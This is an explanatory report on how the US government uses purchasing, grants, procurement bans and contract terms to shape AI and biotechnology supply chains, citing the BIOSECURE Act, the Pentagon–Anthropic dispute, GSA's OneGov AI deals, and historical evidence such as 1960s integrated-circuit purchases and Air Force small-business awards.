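# Public procurement as a tool for governing AI and biotechnology supply chains

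## What does it mean to govern AI and biotechnology through public purchasing?

Public procurement is the purchase of goods and services by government bodies, under rules that private buyers do not face. Governments buy things they need, from aircraft to vaccines, but they also use purchases, grants and subsidies to influence how companies behave. The US federal government now uses its spending to keep certain Chinese companies out of publicly funded drug development and to settle what limits a developer may place on the military's use of its AI.

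Cidara Therapeutics, a small San Diego drug company with no factories of its own, shows how this works. In its March 2025 annual report, it told investors that some of its manufacturers and suppliers were in China. It warned that Congress might revive the BIOSECURE Act, a bill that would force companies to choose between certain Chinese partners and US government funding. That October, Cidara won a contract worth up to $339 million from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the federal body that pays for drugs and vaccines against pandemics and biological attacks. The first $58 million was for making Cidara's influenza drug in the United States "as an addition to the initial commercial supply chain" (The Pharma Letter, *Cidara wins $339 million BARDA contract*, 2025). Cidara did not name its Chinese suppliers, and the award does not show that it dropped them.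 But the BIOSECURE Act became law two months later. Once its rules take effect, a company that takes federal money to research, develop or make a drug will not be able to use a listed Chinese partner for that drug (Spotlight Delaware, 2026).

### Purchases, grants, bans and export controls

In a purchase, the agency pays for a product or service. A grant is money for a public purpose, such as research. The recipient does not repay it, and the agency gets no goods of its own in return. A subsidy is a broader term for public support of a private activity. It can be a grant, a cheap loan, or a tax credit for a company that builds a factory. A funding condition is a duty that a recipient accepts in return for a grant, loan or other subsidy. These categories blur in practice. Cidara's award is a contract, but its first payment serves the same purpose as a factory subsidy.

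The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a common set of procedures and standard clauses, covers nearly all US federal contracts for goods and services, including supply agreements with the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray in *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026). The main way to buy outside the FAR is the "other transaction" agreement, whose terms the two sides negotiate largely from scratch. The military often uses these agreements for prototypes. In July 2025, the Pentagon used one for a two-year deal, worth up to $200 million, with the AI developer Anthropic.

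A procurement ban forbids agencies, and often their contractors or grantees, to buy or use certain suppliers' products. These bans vary considerably in scope. Section 889, a 2018 law, bars federal purchases from the Chinese equipment makers Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, as well as contracts with firms that use their equipment. The BIOSECURE Act is narrower. A contractor may not use a listed company's equipment or services to perform a federal contract, or pay for them with federal grant or loan money. It may still keep that company as a supplier for its other business, as the law firm Covington pointed out in *BIOSECURE Act Moves Closer to Enactment with Inclusion in FY 2026 NDAA* (2025).

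Export controls restrict sellers. They ban or require a license for the sale of listed goods, software or technology to certain foreign buyers or for certain uses, and they bind every exporter, including those that have never had a federal contract. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) reviewed controls since the Cold War and concluded that denial can work where a technology depends on scarce hardware or materials, but will probably fail where it consists almost entirely of software. A procurement ban does not have this problem, since an agency can refuse to buy software as easily as hardware, but its refusal does not stop anyone else from buying.

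### Who decides in the United States

Congress passes the statutes and approves the funding. It can name the excluded suppliers itself, as it did in Section 889, or leave that to the executive. The original BIOSECURE bill named five Chinese companies, but the final Act names none.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets purchasing policy across the government. Since 2014 it has led an effort to make agencies buy common goods as if they were a single customer. *Government Contracting* (2025), from Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office, puts this market at more than $495 billion a year. The BIOSECURE Act also requires OMB to publish the first list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026.

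The FAR Council usually turns statutes of this kind into clauses that contractors agree to. Its members are OMB's procurement office, the Pentagon, the General Services Administration (GSA) and NASA. GSA also negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, and adds its own clauses to the council's.

The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, is by far the largest buyer. It accounted for $521 billion of the $808 billion in contracts that Bloomberg Government counted in *Defense Contracts' 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). It also keeps the 1260H list of companies it identifies as Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Export controls belong to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods need a licence and keeps the Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports need one.

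These bodies can reach different conclusions about the same company. In June 2026 the Pentagon put WuXi AppTec, a large Chinese contract researcher and drug manufacturer, on the 1260H list. A federal court blocked the listing in August, and in November the Pentagon removed the company, as Yicai Global reported in *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From 'Chinese Military Company' List* (2026). OMB may still name WuXi AppTec a biotechnology company of concern because the Act gives it criteria that do not depend on the Pentagon's list, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in its *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2026).

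### The two supply chains

How much a government can do with its money depends on where in the supply chain it spends it. The table lists the stages and the US federal government's role in each.

| Stage | What happens there | Federal role |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | | |
| Chipmaking equipment | A few firms, mostly Dutch, Japanese and American, build the machines that print and etch circuits | Funder only, through subsidies to chip factories |
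| Chips | Designers such as Nvidia order processors from manufacturers such as TSMC | Funder of factories; small buyer |
| Data centres | Operators house, power and cool the chips, and rent out computing | Small buyer |
| Models | Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train general-purpose systems | Small buyer |
| Applications | Firms build finished products on top of models | Large buyer in defence, small buyer elsewhere |
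| **Biotechnology** | | |
| Sequencers and other instruments | Machines read DNA and run experiments | Mainly a funder, through research grants |
| DNA synthesis | Companies make DNA to order for laboratories | Mainly a funder |
| Genetic data | Laboratories and companies collect and analyse sequences | Mainly a funder |
| Contract research and manufacturing | Outside firms test and make drugs for the companies that own them | Mainly a funder, through drug developers |
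| Finished medicines | Drug companies sell to hospitals, insurers and governments | Large buyer |

Private money dominates the AI supply chain. US private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. That is fourteen times what the federal government put into AI contracts and grants in total from 2013 to 2024. European governments committed about $3.7 billion to AI contracts over the same years. AI data centres now have a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, which the report compares to New York state's peak demand. An agency that rents computing in them is one customer among many.

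Federal buying is growing quickly from this low base. Agencies committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts in 2026, up from $675 million in 2024, according to research by the Brookings Institution and the IBM Center for The Business of Government, summarised in the consultancy BP3's *Federal AI Adoption in 2026* (2026). If agencies took up every option, the contracts would be worth $91.8 billion. The Pentagon holds 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and 98.9 per cent of that potential value, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026). That leaves about $1 billion for all the civilian agencies. Potential value may be a poor guide to actual spending, though. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, judge that the government is still experimenting with the technology. The $7.2 billion is also less than one per cent of the roughly $793 billion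 that federal agencies committed to contracts of all kinds in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026).

The government is a minor customer of the AI industry as a whole but a very important one for military AI. Even when buying military AI, it often goes through another company. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, is available on classified military networks through the Maven Smart System, a product of the software company Palantir. The terms that govern Claude's use there may therefore be in a commercial agreement between Anthropic and Palantir, to which the Pentagon is not a party.

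In biotechnology, federal buying power applies at the end of the supply chain. GAO found that drugs and biologicals (vaccines, tissue and similar products) were civilian agencies' top product purchase in fiscal 2025. The government also pays for medicines through Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. Congress exempted both programmes from the BIOSECURE Act, so a company can use a listed manufacturer for a drug that earns federal revenue only through them.

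Further up the chain, the government buys little for itself, but its grants pay for much of what university laboratories buy. Chinese companies matter most at two of these stages: sequencing (BGI, MGI and Complete Genomics) and contract research and manufacturing (WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics). Van der Kley, in *The final BIOSECURE Act*, writes that Americans worry about depending on the contract manufacturers, and also fear that the sequencing companies will use Americans' genetic data to develop new products.

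Many biotechnology companies depend on Chinese manufacturers. In a May 2024 survey by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association, 79 per cent of the 124 responding companies had at least one contract with, or bought at least one product from, a Chinese-owned or China-based contract manufacturer. BioSpace's *WuXi Biologics Faces Uncertain Future in the U.S. After BIOSECURE Blow* reported the survey and an estimate by the data firm GlobalData that US companies were developing 120 drugs with the Chinese companies then named in the BIOSECURE bill. Because the survey counts any contract or product, however small, it measures how common these ties are but gives little indication of how hard they would be to replace.

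### Four uses of the lever

A government can use its money to create demand. A company that knows it has a buyer may invest in a product or factory it would otherwise consider too risky, an effect economists call demand-pull. Antibiotics for resistant infections are a standard example, because doctors hold them in reserve and sales stay low. BARDA gave the US subsidiary of the Japanese drugmaker Shionogi a $119 million contract, with options that could bring it to $482 million, to set up American production of the antibiotic cefiderocol and support purchases of the drug (CIDRAP, *Shionogi secures BARDA contract for cefiderocol for resistant infections, bioterror threats*).

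An agency can also set terms for what it buys, and these may require a supplier to be more cautious or less. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make its contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use", which in effect requires developers to drop restrictions of their own that go beyond the law. GSA has since drafted a similar clause for civilian agencies. A future administration could use the same power to demand safety tests or incident reports.

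Excluding suppliers has drawn more attention than any other use of public purchasing. Besides bans on named companies, some agencies can make a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets them keep a supplier's technology out of their systems and contracts on security grounds. The Pentagon made one against Anthropic in February 2026. An exclusion reaches furthest when it comes with flow-down, which requires a main contractor to impose a term on its subcontractors. Since June 2026 a separate defence law has stopped the Pentagon from contracting directly with companies on the 1260H list. From 30 June 2027 it will also bar contracts for goods or services that contain a listed company's products anywhere in the supply chain. Contractors will then have to know who supplies their suppliers, sometimes several tiers down.

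Finally, a government can attach conditions to the funding it gives out. A research agency can require its grantees to order synthetic DNA only from companies that check orders for dangerous sequences. This requirement influences DNA companies through their customers, even though the agency may never buy DNA and the companies may never have a federal contract. Funding conditions therefore matter most at the stages where the table lists government as a funder.

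### Why use purchasing instead of regulation?

The plainest reason to govern through purchasing is that the government already has the authority. An agency normally needs a statute to regulate a whole industry, followed by a public rulemaking that companies can challenge in court. To set terms for its own purchases, it mostly needs a decision by the officials in charge of buying. Congress did not vote on Hegseth's order, for example, and after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, it negotiated a replacement agreement with OpenAI in a few days.

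Agencies can move that quickly when they write the terms themselves, but procurement bans that go through Congress can be as slow as any other law. The House of Representatives passed a version of the BIOSECURE Act in 2024, and the Act became law at the end of 2025. If agencies use all the time the statute allows, its prohibitions will begin in about August or September 2028.

Purchasing is also politically attractive because an administration that has promised not to regulate AI can still tell developers what it wants as a customer. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, argues in Axios' *AI policy's new power center* that the Trump administration has regulated AI all along through trade restrictions, stakes in private companies and control of research money. Axios also says the Pentagon is such a large buyer that its requirements can become de facto rules and spread beyond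 military systems.

The main objection is that contracts bind only the parties who sign them. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, raises this objection to what she calls "regulation by contract" and adds that such agreements lack the public debate and durability of a statute. For example, a drug developer that funds its research privately can keep using a listed Chinese manufacturer after the BIOSECURE Act takes effect and can sell the resulting drug to American patients. An AI developer that does not want federal business, directly or through a contractor, can likewise ignore the Pentagon's contract terms. Flow-down clauses extend the terms to subcontractors, and funding conditions extend them to grantees, but both still depend on someone in the chain wanting government money.

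## When does a government's custom change what a supplier does?

A company will usually accept a condition on government money if losing the money would cost it more than meeting the condition. The model below expresses this comparison in a few symbols and uses invented numbers to show why the same rule can lead one supplier to change its practices and another to stop selling to the government.

### A model of the supplier's choice

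Suppose a supplier has annual revenue R, and a share g of it depends on government and earns a profit margin m. The government announces a condition, for example that its suppliers stop using a certain Chinese component. The supplier can refuse and lose its government sales, along with m·g·R a year in profit. It can make a separate version for government without the component, at an extra cost of S a year. Or it can drop the component from everything it makes, at a cost of U a year. In this model, the supplier chooses the cheapest option.

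A hypothetical company has revenue of $100 million, 8 per cent of it from government, and a 25 per cent margin. Meeting a government requirement would cost it $1.2 million a year if it made a separate version for government, or $1.6 million if it changed the product for all customers. Refusing would lose it the profit on its government sales, which is 0.25 × 0.08 × $100 million, or $2.0 million. The company therefore makes the government version, and its private customers continue to buy the old product.

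Now suppose the rule, like Part B of Section 889, forbids the component anywhere in the company. A separate version no longer satisfies the government. Changing everything costs $1.6 million, still less than the $2.0 million cost of refusing, so the company drops the component for all its customers.

If government accounts for only 5 per cent of revenue, refusing costs $1.25 million. That is less than $1.6 million, so under the company-wide rule the company leaves the government market. The tipping point g* is the share at which refusing and complying everywhere cost the same:

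g* = U / (m·R) = $1.6 million / (0.25 × $100 million) = 6.4 per cent

Replacing U with S gives a share of 4.8 per cent, above which the company will make a separate version if the rule allows one.

| Government share (g) | Cost of refusing | If the rule covers only what government buys | If the rule covers the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $2.0m | Makes a government version | Complies everywhere |
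| 5% | $1.25m | Makes a government version | Leaves the government market |
| 4% | $1.0m | Leaves the government market | Leaves the government market |

The middle row shows that a company with a government share between 4.8 and 6.4 per cent would supply a compliant product under the narrow rule but would stop supplying the government under the broad one. A higher profit margin lowers the tipping point, to 3.2 per cent at a margin of 50 per cent, because the company gives up more profit with each lost sale.

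Even under the narrow rule, a company will change everything it makes if running two production lines costs more than changing one. Anthropic made a similar choice in June 2026, though over an export control. The Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the company disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions.

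### What the model leaves out

Real suppliers negotiate, whereas the supplier in the model only reacts to a condition the government announces. A sole supplier can often make an agency withdraw a condition because the agency cannot buy elsewhere. US purchasing rules also help the supplier. Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that agencies most often buy AI as an ordinary commercial product, under a part of the FAR that limits their power to demand more than is customary in the market. An agency that orders through GSA's pre-negotiated contracts generally has to accept the terms GSA agreed to.

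The Pentagon had more flexibility in the "other transaction" agreements it signed in 2025 with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. It could also turn to another developer, as it did to OpenAI after breaking with Anthropic. Tillipman adds that if bargaining hard could get a company designated a supply chain risk, the company has a strong incentive to accept whatever terms the government offers. She expects this to produce worse contracts, because a frightened supplier will also not point out terms that fail to protect the government.

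A company that refuses can also lose private customers. Corporate buyers often treat prominent government work as a sign that a technology company is trustworthy, according to a report by The Information summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Teams With AWS to Strengthen Government Partnerships*. Anthropic described the reverse effect in court filings in March 2026, after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. It said that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts about their association with it, and that one financial technology company had cut a $10 million contract to $5 million. Talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions had also run into trouble. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports these figures. Anthropic had an incentive to estimate its losses generously, because it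 was asking a court to block the designation. But it also warned investors in its October share prospectus that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protections, however the litigation ended (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

A company also has less reason to refuse a purchasing condition if it thinks the law will soon require the same of everyone, since it would then have to pay for the change anyway.

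Finally, g can be much larger than a company's own sales to government, because flow-down adds revenue from government contractors. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic went further than an ordinary flow-down clause. It banned defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The effect can also spread up and down the supply chain. Figma, a design software company that sells federal agencies AI features built on Claude, told investors in May 2026 that the dispute could harm its government sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026).

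### Do private buyers follow the government?

In the model, private customers get a different product only if the supplier changes everything it makes. Private customers may also choose to follow a government's lead, and some of the best evidence that they do comes from the construction industry.

Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied California cities that required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard. The standard was nearly always LEED, a certification scheme run by the non-profit US Green Building Council. The rules did not apply to private developers, but Simcoe and Toffel wanted to know whether those developers registered more LEED buildings anyway.

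Cities that adopt such rules tend to be larger, richer and greener than others, and might have had more green buildings anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared 26 adopting cities with 180 non-adopting ones that had similar populations and similar shares of Toyota Prius cars, which they used as a sign of residents' environmental tastes. The matched groups were also similar in income, education and amount of new construction. The study left out the state's four largest cities because they had no comparable match.

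By 2008, each year a city had had its policy was associated with 2.1 more private LEED registrations, about 30 per cent of the matched sample's average total of 7.4. In 80 cities that bordered an adopter, each year of the neighbour's policy was associated with an increase of about 12 per cent, measured against 291 matched controls. The increase in bordering cities is an important check, because a city hall that quietly favoured green projects when issuing building permits could have raised registrations within its own borders but is unlikely to have raised them in the next town.

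Simcoe and Toffel found weaker support in a second test, which compared the same cities before and after adoption. The rise among adopters was substantial but not statistically significant, while the rise among their neighbours was significant. With only 26 adopters, the test may have been too small to detect a real effect. The evidence that private developers followed is fairly good, but the 30 per cent figure is uncertain.

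Simcoe and Toffel explain this as a coordination problem. Developers were waiting for architects and contractors who knew the standard, who were in turn waiting for developers to want it. Municipal buildings gave the professionals a reason to train. Adopting cities gained about nine more accredited professionals a year than their controls, although this estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Simcoe and Toffel also found that the supply of professionals and the demand for LEED buildings each increased the other. They found no sign that the rules worked by publicising LEED, since the effect was no larger in cities with greener voters. They also cite earlier work by Corts, which found that local filling stations began to supply more ethanol when government agencies bought cars that could run on either petrol or ethanol.

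This route to influence differs from the one in the model. A private developer with no city contracts had nothing to lose by ignoring the rule, but the rule made it easier to find people who could build to the standard. Building green could also pay for itself, as several studies found that certified buildings earned rents three to five per cent higher than others. Some developers may also have been preparing for regulation, since a statewide green building policy took effect in August 2009, just after the study period.

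These conditions do not hold everywhere. Governments account for 26 per cent of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, and Simcoe and Toffel warn against extrapolating to markets where the government's share is small or where buyers gain little from the change. Both warnings apply to many procurement bans. A company that gives up a cheap Chinese supplier gets no equivalent of the rent premium, so private buyers have less reason to copy a ban voluntarily.

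### How much do AI developers depend on government?

The leading AI developers appear to get only a very small share of their revenue directly from the government. Anthropic's figures are the clearest because its executives had to give them in court. In March 2026 the company expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector that year. It attributed more than $150 million of recurring revenue to existing and expected Pentagon contracts. Its total revenue was then running at more than $19 billion a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). That makes the public-sector share about 2.6 per cent and the Pentagon's about 0.8 per cent.

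The share has probably fallen since, because the rest of the business grew so fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion. At that annual rate, $500 million a year in government sales would be about 0.7 per cent of revenue, though those sales may also have changed.

The Pentagon also seems to account for little of OpenAI's revenue. One source told The Information that its Pentagon deal would bring in "just millions of dollars" over 15 months, while the company projected revenue of $30 billion for 2026. Even $50 million over the 15 months would be less than 0.2 per cent of that projection. But the Pentagon is only one of OpenAI's government customers, and outsiders cannot easily add up what the others spend. Other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on the federal spending website, as Poulson points out in an article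 on OpenAI's military work. Agencies also buy through intermediaries such as Amazon Web Services, which has agreed to sell OpenAI's products to them.

At the model's 25 per cent margin, Anthropic's $500 million of public-sector sales would yield $125 million in profit a year. At the 11 per cent adjusted operating margin that Mowshowitz gives for the third quarter, they would yield $55 million. If only those sales mattered, the company would refuse any condition that cost more to meet than the profit they yielded.

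A supplier could meet a government's conditions in a separate version of its product, which would be cheaper than changing the product for everyone. OpenAI already sells ChatGPT Gov, which runs in Microsoft's government cloud and has extra controls to help agencies meet security rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Conditions on access, data storage or permitted uses can apply only to such a version, so other customers may never notice them. A condition on how a developer trains its models would be harder to confine to one version, because training a second model costs far more than adding controls.

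Counting contractors and private customers raises the share of revenue at stake. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the share at stake was more than 10 per cent of the revenue rate at the time, about four times the share from direct sales. Yet Anthropic went to court instead of accepting the Pentagon's terms, so its decision did not depend on direct sales alone. Its quarterly revenue later reached an annual rate more than three times the March figure, so the dispute evidently did not cripple the company, but nobody can observe what it would have earned otherwise.

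### The $1 deals

GSA's OneGov programme treats the government as a single buyer to increase its bargaining power (Nextgov, *GSA inks OneGov deal with Grok AI*, 2025). In August and September 2025, it obtained AI tools for almost nothing. GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT at $1 per agency, then Claude at the same price for all three branches of government. Google then offered Gemini at $0.47 per agency, and xAI offered Grok at $0.42 for 18 months.

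By the summer of 2026 the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic deals were a month from expiry, and FedScoop could find no public plan for what came next. In September GSA and OpenAI agreed on a new arrangement under which agencies pay for what they use, at half the normal price. It runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) adds that the company is waiving its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and extending the offer to state, local and tribal governments. The table compares the first offers with those on GSA's price list, GSA's *Buy SI*, in late November. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.)

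| Developer | First OneGov price, 2025 | Price in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

GSA says the AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The savings figure may be too high, because agencies might have bought far less at the normal price.

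The low prices meant that GSA could hardly use the contract itself as leverage. A developer that charges $1 has almost no revenue to lose by walking away, and it may save money, since it pays for the computing power behind every answer. Developers presumably accepted these terms to win later sales and the reputation that comes with government work, so GSA could still bargain with the prospect of future business. The usage-based deals give developers real income to protect, and that income grows as agencies use the tools more.

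Heavy use also makes agencies more dependent on the developers. OpenAI's new deal has no minimum order, so an agency can stop paying at any time, but staff who have built their work around ChatGPT may find it hard to give up. Tillipman warns that buying AI on commercial terms already makes it hard for the government to protect itself against such lock-in. An agency that wants to attach a costly condition has the most bargaining power while it can still switch to another developer.

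## Does government demand speed up a new technology?

A company that sells mainly to private customers can refuse the government's terms and keep most of its sales, but some products have no private customers when they first appear. The integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon, is the standard example of demand-pull, in which demand for a product drives its development. In 1962 federal agencies bought every integrated circuit that US manufacturers shipped. The circuits cost an average of $50 each, which was too expensive for almost anyone except the builders of missiles and spacecraft. In 1968 the average price was $2.33 and private customers bought most of the output.

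### Integrated circuits in the 1960s

Two federal decisions moved integrated circuits into large-scale production. NASA announced in 1962 that it would use them in its Apollo spacecraft's guidance computers, and the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile's guidance system. The table shows what happened to the market, using figures from the economist John Tilton's 1971 history of the industry. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) also relies on that history.

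| Year | Total US shipments | Federal share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4m | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16m | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | $41m | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79m | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148m | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228m | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | $312m | 37% | $2.33 |

The federal share includes NASA and a few civilian agencies as well as the military, and Tilton estimated it for the first three years. Other sources put it lower, and Mowery also gives a series in which government bought 55 per cent of integrated circuits in 1965, against Tilton's 72 per cent. Both series show the same decline, and by 1978 the government's share had fallen to 10 per cent. Federal purchases grew from $4 million in 1962 to $115 million in 1968, but private purchases grew faster.

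### How an assured buyer helps

Government orders most directly affect the risk of investing in a new technology. In a hypothetical example, a production line costs $60 million, and the company thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that private customers will want the product. If they do, the company will earn $120 million before the cost of the line, and otherwise nothing. The expected return is 0.4 × $120 million, or $48 million, which is less than the line costs, so the company does not build it. If the government then places a firm order that will earn the company $20 million whether or not private customers buy, the expected return rises to $68 million and the line is worth building.

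A government order can change a company's decision even when it is a minority of expected sales. In the 1950s IBM forecast that it would sell 250 of its model 650 computers, 50 of them to the federal government. Those 50 influenced its decision to put the machine into full-scale development, according to Mowery, and IBM went on to sell 1,800. But if the company in the example already thought private demand was 80 per cent likely, it would expect to earn $96 million without the government's order. The order would then add to its profit without changing what it built.

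Orders also lower the cost of each unit, because manufacturers get better at making a product the more of it they make. Economists describe this with a learning curve:

C(Q) = C₁ × Q^(−b)

C₁ is the cost of the first unit, Q is the number made so far, and b measures how fast the company learns. Each doubling of Q cuts the cost by the same percentage. Tilton estimated the cut at 20 to 30 per cent for early semiconductors, and the table fits that fairly well. Dividing the value of shipments by the average price gives about 80,000 circuits in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Cumulative output therefore doubled between 11 and 12 times while the price fell by 95 per cent, or about 23 per cent per doubling. Prices are only a rough guide to costs, since competition also pushes them down.

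The military bought semiconductor devices early, when they were still expensive. In the middle and late 1950s, it paid about twice as much per device as private buyers did, partly because it wanted higher quality. Its orders brought prices down far enough that computer makers and other private customers started to buy.

Early use also reveals faults, particularly when the customer is demanding. *Procuring Innovation* (Price, 2015) describes how Fairchild Semiconductor, then a start-up, struggled in 1958 to make transistors for the Minuteman programme. The missile needed transistors hundreds of times more reliable than any then available, and Fairchild's were failing at random. Tests showed that a tap as light as a pencil's could knock specks of metal loose and cause a short circuit. Jean Hoerni, a Fairchild physicist, solved the problem by leaving a protective layer of oxide over the transistor.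 Manufacturers later used this method to make integrated circuits.

The military also bought from companies with little record as defence suppliers, such as Texas Instruments. To avoid depending on one factory, it required each supplier to arrange a "second source", another American company that could make an identical part, so suppliers had to share designs and production know-how with competitors. European defence ministries mostly bought from established contractors. Mowery credits the American approach with bringing in new companies and creating intense competition.

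### Why the case does not prove cause

The price of integrated circuits fell while the government was buying them, but nobody can observe what would have happened without those purchases. Private companies might have started buying a few years later than they did, or at almost the same time. Texas Instruments knew from the beginning that there would be a commercial market, and one of its first demonstration projects was a small computer.

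Other US government policies could have had the same effect. In the late 1950s the government funded nearly a quarter of the semiconductor industry's research and development (R&D). A 1956 antitrust settlement also led AT&T, whose laboratory had invented the transistor, to license its patents to anyone at nominal rates. However, one piece of evidence supports the effect of the purchases themselves. The military paid for little of the work by which Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments invented the integrated circuit. The company risked its own money to win large contracts, so Mowery argues that the prospect of them acted much like a prize.

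Another problem with using the integrated circuit as evidence is that people remember it because it succeeded. The microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on one chip, appeared about a decade later with no comparable military role. Makers of electronic calculators provided the initial demand. When the Pentagon tried to lead the industry again in 1980, it largely failed.

By then military buyers accounted for roughly a tenth of US semiconductor sales, and military chips had fallen behind commercial ones. The Pentagon's Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme was supposed to close the gap in six years for a little over $200 million. It took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and, in Mowery's judgement, missed its objectives because commercial products now dominated the market. Intel refused to take part. Participating companies put in about $300 million of their own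 money, then complained that secrecy rules kept them from using the results in commercial products. Even within the military, managers of weapons programmes did not want to risk untried chips. In 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was getting new circuit cards that used the programme's chips.

### When do research awards lead to new products?

Some of the best causal evidence comes from a change in how the US Air Force funds research at small companies. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) examines the Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which pays small companies to develop technology that federal agencies might use. Traditionally the Air Force specified what it wanted, often very narrowly; one competition asked for an alternative to the silver paint used on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added "open" competitions, in which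 companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

Companies that win awards are probably better than those that lose, so simply comparing the two groups would exaggerate the awards' effect. Howell and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Air Force's selection process. Three evaluators score each proposal independently, and the Air Force ranks the proposals by score and funds those above a cutoff. Companies just above the cutoff should be much like those just below it, so any later difference between them is probably due to the award. The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. The study followed them until early 2023.

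| Outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Later defence contract outside the programme | +11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Later venture capital investment | +12 points | No positive effect |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Another award from the same programme | No effect | More likely |

These effects are large, with increases equal to 69 per cent of the sample average for later defence contracts and 178 per cent for venture capital. The contracts matter most for demand-pull, because the military can put a technology from this programme into use only through a separate contract.

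More surprisingly, conventional awards had no effect on the winners' technology, even though these winners had the same potential customer as the winners of open awards. The conventional awards only made them more likely to win further small awards, which Howell and colleagues regard as an undesirable form of lock-in. They found the same lack of effect in the years before open competitions existed, so it cannot be explained simply by the open programme taking the best projects.

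Howell and colleagues think open awards work because they let a company show the military something the military did not know it could use. The company can then tell investors that a very large customer is interested. One winner, though far from a typical one, is Anduril, which makes high-tech weapons and software. It got its first federal contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

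The comparison between open and conventional competitions is less reliable than the comparison between winners and losers, because companies were not randomly assigned to one type or the other. Applicants to open competitions were younger and more often based in places like Silicon Valley. Among other checks, Howell and colleagues found that open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to conventional competitions, and that conventional awards increased patenting when the topic was less narrowly specified. Both results suggest that openness itself helps. One of the four researchers, Jason Rathje, worked for the Air Force, though the study's design left little room to choose a flattering comparison group.

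### Do companies add their own money?

Government money can also replace money a company would have spent on a project anyway, without raising total spending on the project. Economists call this crowding out. If the prospect of government sales leads the company to spend more of its own money, they call it crowding in.

Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, studied 4,520 publicly traded US companies, matched to $5.9 trillion of federal contracts between 1980 and 2015. In a January 2023 revision, they estimated that an extra $10 million in federal R&D contracts led a company to spend $4.7 million more of its own money on R&D. The company also published 3 per cent more scientific papers and employed 10 per cent more renowned scientists, but did not file more patents.

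They explain this by what they call guaranteed demand. An agency often gives a production contract to the company that does the best research, without holding another competition. On average the contractors in the study received $18 million a year in R&D contracts and $93 million in contracts for products and services, so spending heavily to win the research stage can be worthwhile. In April 2021 NASA chose SpaceX alone to continue developing a lander to take astronauts to the Moon. A losing competitor, Blue Origin, offered to cover up to $2 billion of the project's costs to be let back in.

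A booming industry might win more contracts and also do more research, even if neither caused the other. Belenzon and Cioaca therefore used changes in contracts that had little to do with any one company, such as windfalls that Congress gave to particular agencies and the reallocation of spending after the Cold War. Their evidence that guaranteed demand explains the effect is more indirect, because agencies do not write the promise of later sales into research contracts and federal data do not link production contracts to the research that led to them. They did find the effect where such a promise should matter most, in research that a company would struggle to turn into private sales.

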